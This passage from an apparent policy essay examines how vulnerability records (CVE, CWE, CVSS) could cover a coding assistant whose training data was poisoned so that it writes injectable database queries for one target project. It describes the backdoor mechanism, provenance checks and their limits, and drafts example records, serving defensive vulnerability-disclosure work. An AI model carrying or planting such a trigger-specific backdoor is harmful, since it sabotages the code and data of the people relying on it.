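A signature check helps narrow down when the tampering happened. If the signed file has the backdoor, it must have got in before the supplier signed the file, through the training data, a later fine-tune or direct editing of the weights, rather than on the download site or the company's own machines. If the company's copy has the backdoor and fails the check, but the supplier's original passes and has no backdoor, somebody probably altered the copy after it was signed. That is strong evidence against poor training, because an accident in training would have affected the original too. The company should still rule out an innocent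 change, such as a colleague's fine-tune saved under the old name.

Records of the training data can further narrow down the source of a backdoor. A useful record would list each file's hash, its source, when the supplier collected it, and which model versions were trained on it. If 200 files imitating the target project first appear in the data for version 2.1, and version 2.0 doesn't have the backdoor, those files are the obvious ones to suspect. The supplier can also use the record to identify which account to investigate.

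Such a record is only as reliable as whoever keeps it, because a supplier that planted the backdoor could leave out the poisoned files and sign the record anyway. Outsiders could check it by repeating the training, but that is expensive, and small differences in hardware or software can produce slightly different weights from the same data. Even a complete record of the data would not expose the malicious trainer in Goldwasser and colleagues' construction, who uses unpoisoned data but tampers with the random numbers in the training process. The record would also have to show where those numbers came from.

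Even an honest and complete record of the training data can't show that the data was clean when the supplier collected it. A hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since then. If an attacker altered a tutorial on a well-known website before the supplier downloaded it, the record would correctly list the website as the source and show no changes since the download. An author's signature on the tutorial would show who published it, but not whether an unsafe query in it was deliberate.

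## Whether a record needs proof of cause or a minimum severity

Investigators may know what version 2.1 does in the target project months before they know why, and they may never find out. A CNA that receives their report can publish a record based on the behaviour or wait for proof that somebody poisoned the model. The CNA must also decide whether a flaw that affects a single project is serious enough for the CVE list.

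### Why the behaviour may be enough

If a web application has a query open to injection, its users need the same patch whether the programmer introduced the flaw by accident or on purpose. The looser second part of the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability also emphasizes the effect of a flaw over its cause, and it matches a definition that CERT/CC was already using in 2020. That definition doesn't require an attacker's intent. Spring and colleagues quote it along with some possible causes of a vulnerability: software defects, configuration and design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems, and changes in the environment.

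MITRE takes a similar view in CWE, its catalogue of weakness types. Version 4.20, released in April 2026, has an AI category, CWE-1446. In a note on the category's page, *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, MITRE explains that CWE describes most weaknesses as potentially insecure "behavior", which can come from design, code, configuration or data. MITRE also thinks AI specialists make too much of the distinction between "control" (a program's instructions) and "data" (what the instructions work on). On this view, a backdoor can be a weakness even though it consists of numbers rather than instructions. But the note covers how to classify weaknesses, not which models should get CVE records.

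CVE-2019-8760 shows that a record can describe a model's behaviour without giving its cause. According to Apple's *About the security content of iOS 13* (2019), a three-dimensional replica of an iPhone's owner could unlock the phone through Face ID, its facial recognition system. Apple fixed this in iOS 13 by improving the machine learning models behind Face ID. The entry doesn't explain why the earlier models accepted the replica. They may have been trained on too few replicas, but whatever the cause, users only had to install iOS 13.

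In CIRCL's copy of the record, *CVE-2019-8760* (2019), the field for the type of flaw contains a sentence about what the replica could do and no CWE number. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw as CWE-287, authentication issues, in its own *CVE-2019-8760* (2019). That type covers any product that fails to check properly that people are who they claim to be, whether by face or by password.

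The Face ID record is only a partial precedent for version 2.1. It names iOS rather than the Face ID models as the affected product, as NVIDIA would want. Face ID is also meant to keep strangers out, so letting one in clearly violated a security policy. For a coding assistant, the policy against sabotaging users is usually only implicit.

### Why the cause still matters

If behaviour alone were enough for a record, every coding assistant could get one, just as records like CVE-tee could end up covering every image model. Proof of poisoning would distinguish a sabotaged assistant from an ordinary one by showing that somebody had compromised version 2.1 in particular.

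But we can draw that line by behaviour as well as by intent. A rate of 70 per cent in one project and 2 per cent elsewhere already sets version 2.1 apart from its competitors, which answers NVIDIA's question about uniqueness. If an honest supplier accidentally released a model with the same gap, its customers would need the same warning. Behaviour should be enough for a record when it is specific, repeatable and tied to named versions, unlike a general tendency to write weak code.

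Intent affects how likely an attack is, because someone who plants a flaw presumably means to use it, whereas an accidental flaw may go unnoticed for years. A company with limited time could reasonably deal with the planted flaw first. This justifies adding the cause to a record once investigators know it, but not delaying the record until then.

The cause also matters to people who have never installed version 2.1. If the attacker left the planted files on the public web, other suppliers may have collected them too. Those suppliers could search their own training data if the record, or a page it links to, listed the files' hashes. If they knew only about the behaviour, they would have little reason to suspect their own models. If an intruder put the files into the supplier's private storage, other suppliers are probably safe, but that supplier's other models may not be.

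Suppose two suppliers' assistants both write injectable queries for the same project. A CNA that doesn't know why would probably give each assistant its own identifier. If the same planted files turned out to be responsible, two identifiers could still make sense, since each supplier can retrain its model independently. But customers and other suppliers would benefit from knowing about the connection, and the CVE Program recommends that CNAs explain how identifiers are related when this would clarify their decisions.

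At a CVE Program workshop in October 2025, Steve Christey Coley and Connor Mullaly presented a project to match CVE records to their root causes in CWE. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Technical Workshop Meeting Notes 2025* (2025), doing this quickly and effectively would build trust in the records and make trends easier to study. For a poisoned model, though, the root cause isn't obvious.

### Which type of weakness fits

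MITRE says in its note on version 4.20 that distinguishing common attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible is still difficult. The distinction is easy in SQL injection, where the attack is the command someone types and the weakness is the careless way the program builds its query.

In data poisoning, the attack is planting the files. The weakness could be either the supplier's practice of training on files without checking where they came from or the finished model's tendency to write injectable queries in one project. An investigator can establish the tendency just by testing the model, but has to know the cause to blame the training process. The model is also what customers install, so a record for version 2.1 should describe what the model does.

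MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* lists 17 of the catalogue's 944 weaknesses. Thirteen are general software flaws that often appear in AI products, such as SQL injection's relative, command injection. The other four are specific to AI:

- CWE-1039 covers recognition systems that fail to detect or handle inputs altered to fool them.
- CWE-1426 covers products that don't properly check the output of a generative model.
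- CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts in a way that allows prompt injection.
- CWE-1434 covers products that run a generative model with settings that cause too many errors.

None of the 17 names poisoned training data or weights. CWE-1426 comes close, but it applies to a product that uses a model, so it would put the flaw in the programmers' editor rather than in version 2.1. CWE-1434 covers only errors that come from a setting, such as how randomly the model chooses its words, although the problem it describes, an unacceptably high rate of wrong or unexpected outputs, sounds like version 2.1 in the target project. A CNA can't use category 1446 itself either, because MITRE prohibits people from classifying real vulnerabilities by category.

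An older entry outside this list, CWE-506 ("Embedded Malicious Code"), fits better if investigators have proved poisoning, though a CNA would have to stretch "code" to include weights. A CNA that used it would also be accusing somebody of malice, so the entry is unsuitable while the flaw could still be an accident.

CWE has had this gap since at least 2020. Spring and colleagues compared the catalogue with a list of 11 deliberate ways to make machine learning fail, including poisoning and backdoors, drawn from work led by Microsoft and Harvard. Only one of the 11 had a CWE entry in 2020 (CWE-1039), and the paper suggested at least ten more were needed. MITRE's three newer AI-specific entries cover other problems. An entry for models with hidden behaviour that depends on the input would help CNAs, particularly if they could use it without knowing whether anyone had planted the behaviour.

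### Whether only serious flaws should get records

OpenAI gives identifiers only to flaws in its products that it considers exploitable and important. One could argue for a similar minimum across the whole CVE list, so that security teams don't spend time on backdoors that almost nobody can exploit.

Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, by contrast, any public disclosure that meets the programme's criteria should get a record "regardless of severity level". In this six-month trial, leading AI companies would assign identifiers to the flaws they find in other people's software. They may soon find these flaws faster than existing procedures can handle. The companies must still have a process for coordinating the disclosure of medium- and high-severity flaws.

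Under the pilot, the company should not assign an identifier to a flaw that an outsider can reach only in an installation that is unsupported or has no meaningful security relevance in the real world. The CVE Program suggests having a language model consider whether a vulnerable installation is "guaranteed or even likely". This exclusion doesn't depend on severity, so it rules out even a catastrophic flaw if the installation is unrealistic, and a minor flaw in a common installation could still get a record.

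The CVE Program wrote the pilot for AI companies that find flaws, not as a policy on backdoors in their own models, and the pilot supplements the general rules rather than replacing them. Still, realism seems a better test than severity for a poisoned model. Realism depends mainly on whether an attacker can reach the software that contains the flaw and exploit it. Version 2.1 passes if the target project uses the assistant and puts the queries it writes into a public website. A model that wrote injectable queries only for a database system nobody uses anymore would fail.

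How widely a model is used matters more for deciding which models to test than for deciding which backdoors to record. The CVE Program recommends that companies in the pilot prioritize testing critical software and widely deployed products. Its general rules require only that a product has been publicly available. This broader rule suits backdoors, because an attacker may tailor an obscure model to one company and need only a single download.

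A record is more useful when a remedy is available, but a remedy shouldn't be required either, and the general rules don't require one. Companies in the pilot must propose a fix or another way to limit the harm when they can, unless the supplier doesn't want proposals.

A minimum severity would work especially badly for a backdoor with one target. Suppose 10,000 companies use version 2.1, and one of them owns the target project. The backdoor is almost harmless to 9,999 of them but could be disastrous for the other, so an average would hide the danger. Requiring a minimum score would also delay publication until somebody had calculated the score. CIRCL's copy of the Face ID record has no CVSS score, but readers could still learn that they needed iOS 13.

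### Two draft records

The table below gives two versions of a record for the coding assistant. In the first, investigators have found the planted files and proved that somebody put them there deliberately. In the second, they have measured the behaviour but don't know what caused it. The product and its details are invented, and the identifier begins with CVE-1900, a prefix that the CVE Program recommends for examples.

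| Field | Poisoning proved | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-1900-0001 | CVE-1900-0001 |
| Product | Example Code Assistant, downloadable weights | Example Code Assistant, downloadable weights |
| Versions | 2.1 affected; 2.0 and 2.2 unaffected | 2.1 affected; 2.0 unknown |
| Weakness type | CWE-506, as the nearest match | "Writes injectable database queries in certain files" |
| Description | An attacker planted files in the training data of version 2.1. The model writes injectable database queries in one project's files. | Version 2.1 writes injectable database queries far more often in one project's files than elsewhere. The cause is unknown. |
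| Remedy | Install version 2.2, trained without the planted files. Review code written with 2.1. | Stop using version 2.1. Review code written with it. No confirmed fix yet. |
| Public reference | Supplier's advisory, with the planted files' hashes | Researchers' report, with their test results |

The company with forty machines would do much the same thing on the first day with or without proof of poisoning. It would find version 2.1, remove it, and start checking its code. With proof, the company would know more about which versions are safe and have a replacement to install, and other suppliers would have something to search for.

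The weakness type is harder to fill in. SQL injection (CWE-89) would be the right type for an application that contains one of the queries, but the assistant doesn't run those queries itself. The CNA could leave the type out for now, but it may not have to. The rules require only either the type or the cause of a vulnerability, and they don't require a CWE number. A short description of the behaviour, like the one in the Face ID record, may be enough for the second version.

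Both versions need a public reference with enough information to support the record, because a CVE record cannot be the first and only place where a flaw becomes public. Providing one could be difficult while the trigger is secret, but researchers could publish their method and the two rates without naming the project.

### What severity score it would get

Version 3.1 of CVSS turns each fact about an attack into a number. Here the attacker works over a network (0.85) and doesn't need an account on the victim's systems (0.85). The attack is complex because it depends on things the attacker can't control, such as the supplier collecting the planted files (0.44). A programmer also has to accept the query (0.62). These numbers give a score for how easy the flaw is to exploit:

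exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 ≈ 1.62

An injectable query can expose and alter confidential records, so the impact on both confidentiality and integrity is high (0.56 each). The example assumes no effect on availability (0):

combined impact = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) ≈ 0.806

The remaining choice is the scope, meaning whether a flaw in one component harms another component with its own security controls. If the harm stays within the assistant's own scope, the score is:

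6.42 × 0.806 + 1.62 ≈ 6.8

If the harm extends to the software that programmers write with the assistant, the formula becomes:

1.08 × [7.52 × (0.806 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.806 − 0.02)¹⁵ + 1.62] ≈ 8.0

The higher score seems more accurate, because the exposed records are in the project's database rather than in the assistant. Someone who treats the assistant and its code as one system could still argue for 6.8. CVSS rates scores from 4.0 to 6.9 as medium and from 7.0 to 8.9 as high, so if only high scores justified a record, this choice alone could determine whether version 2.1 qualified.

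The Face ID flaw also scores 6.8, for nearly the opposite reasons. According to Aqua Security's *CVE-2019-8760* (2019), the attacker needs physical access to the phone, which makes the score much lower. But with that access, the attack is simple, needs no help from the owner, and has a high impact on availability as well as confidentiality and integrity. A company couldn't tell from the equal scores that one flaw requires a stolen phone and the other a poisoned coding assistant.

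CVSS also leaves out much of what a company would want to know about version 2.1. The score doesn't take into account how many people use the assistant or whether the company owns the target project. It would be the same if the model wrote injectable queries 10 per cent of the time instead of 70. It doesn't cover the queries already in the project's code either. A query that anyone could exploit on a public website, without further help from a programmer, would get its own score of 9.1.

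The base score is the same whether somebody poisoned the model or trained it badly. CVSS 3.1 has an optional adjustment, called report confidence, for cases where researchers can reproduce a problem but aren't sure of its root cause. It would lower a score of 8.0 to 7.7, which is a small reduction given how little is known about the cause.

The CVE Program recommends that companies in its pilot add a Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) analysis where practical. SSVC is a method for choosing a response, such as acting immediately or keeping watch, based on how a flaw affects a particular organisation. It better suits a backdoor with a single target. The company that owns the target project should act at once, while a company that uses version 2.1 for unrelated work could replace it at the next routine update. The record can't include the result for every company, so companies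 would still have to do part of the analysis themselves.

### Changing a record when the cause becomes known

Suppose a CNA publishes the second draft, with the cause unknown, and the supplier later finds 200 planted files. The CNA can keep the same identifier and revise the record. The CVE Program recommends an update whenever important information changes, and a CNA that left the type blank must fill it in once it knows enough. The CNA could also change the status of version 2.0 from "unknown" to "unaffected" and add version 2.2 as the fix. If version 2.2 later turned out to contain part of the backdoor, the CNA could give the remaining part a new identifier or keep using the old one.

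The investigation might instead find that the files came from a student who meant no harm. The CNA could add that explanation without withdrawing the record, because version 2.1 would still write injectable queries in the target project. If the CNA had published the first draft too early, it would have to remove an accusation that customers, journalists and perhaps the student had already read. This is a strong practical reason to describe the behaviour first and add the cause later.

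If repeated tests found no difference between the target project and other projects, the CNA could reject the record and explain why. It could also merge two records that turned out to describe the same flaw, or split one that covered two separate flaws. A later change in the CVE Program's rules would not by itself undo the record, because rule changes don't apply retroactively.

The supplier might dispute the record. Under the policy that the CVE Program (2022) adopted in September 2022, anyone disputing a record first sent their reasons to the responsible CNA, which had three business days to acknowledge them and normally another five to decide. They could appeal the decision to the Root, then to the Top-Level Root, and possibly to the Council of Roots, whose decision was final. These deadlines may have changed, because VulDB, a vulnerability database and CNA, lists a second version of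 the policy, in force since 2 July 2025.

Under the 2022 policy, a supplier or other party could dispute a record that lacked enough information to recreate the vulnerability. This matters particularly for backdoors, because a CNA that withholds the trigger to protect the target project makes the record easier to dispute. The CNA could reduce this problem by giving the supplier the trigger in confidence, unless it suspects that the supplier planted the backdoor.

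A disputed CVE record can stay on the list. NIST says a CVE identifier may get a "disputed" tag when the supplier or another authoritative party challenges the vulnerability's validity. The current rules require an explanation alongside the tag. According to We Speak CVE's *CVE Records States and Tags*, the tag can be temporary or indefinite. In practice, it often lasts. In *All American CVE Rejects*, the security company runZero's analysis of records from 2025, about 85 per cent of those that became disputed after publication were still on the list with the tag, and only 18 had been rejected.

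According to CVE Program minutes, the CVE Board has discussed permanently disputed records, and members suggested sharing the work of resolving disputes more widely. Poisoned models could easily add to the number of such records, because tests often can't establish intent. The supplier of version 2.1 might accept that the model writes injectable queries in the target project but deny that anyone poisoned it. If the record alleged poisoning, the supplier could dispute it, and the "disputed" tag might lead customers to doubt the whole warning. A record that described only the behaviour would give the supplier much less to dispute, and customers could remove the model while the argument about its cause continued.
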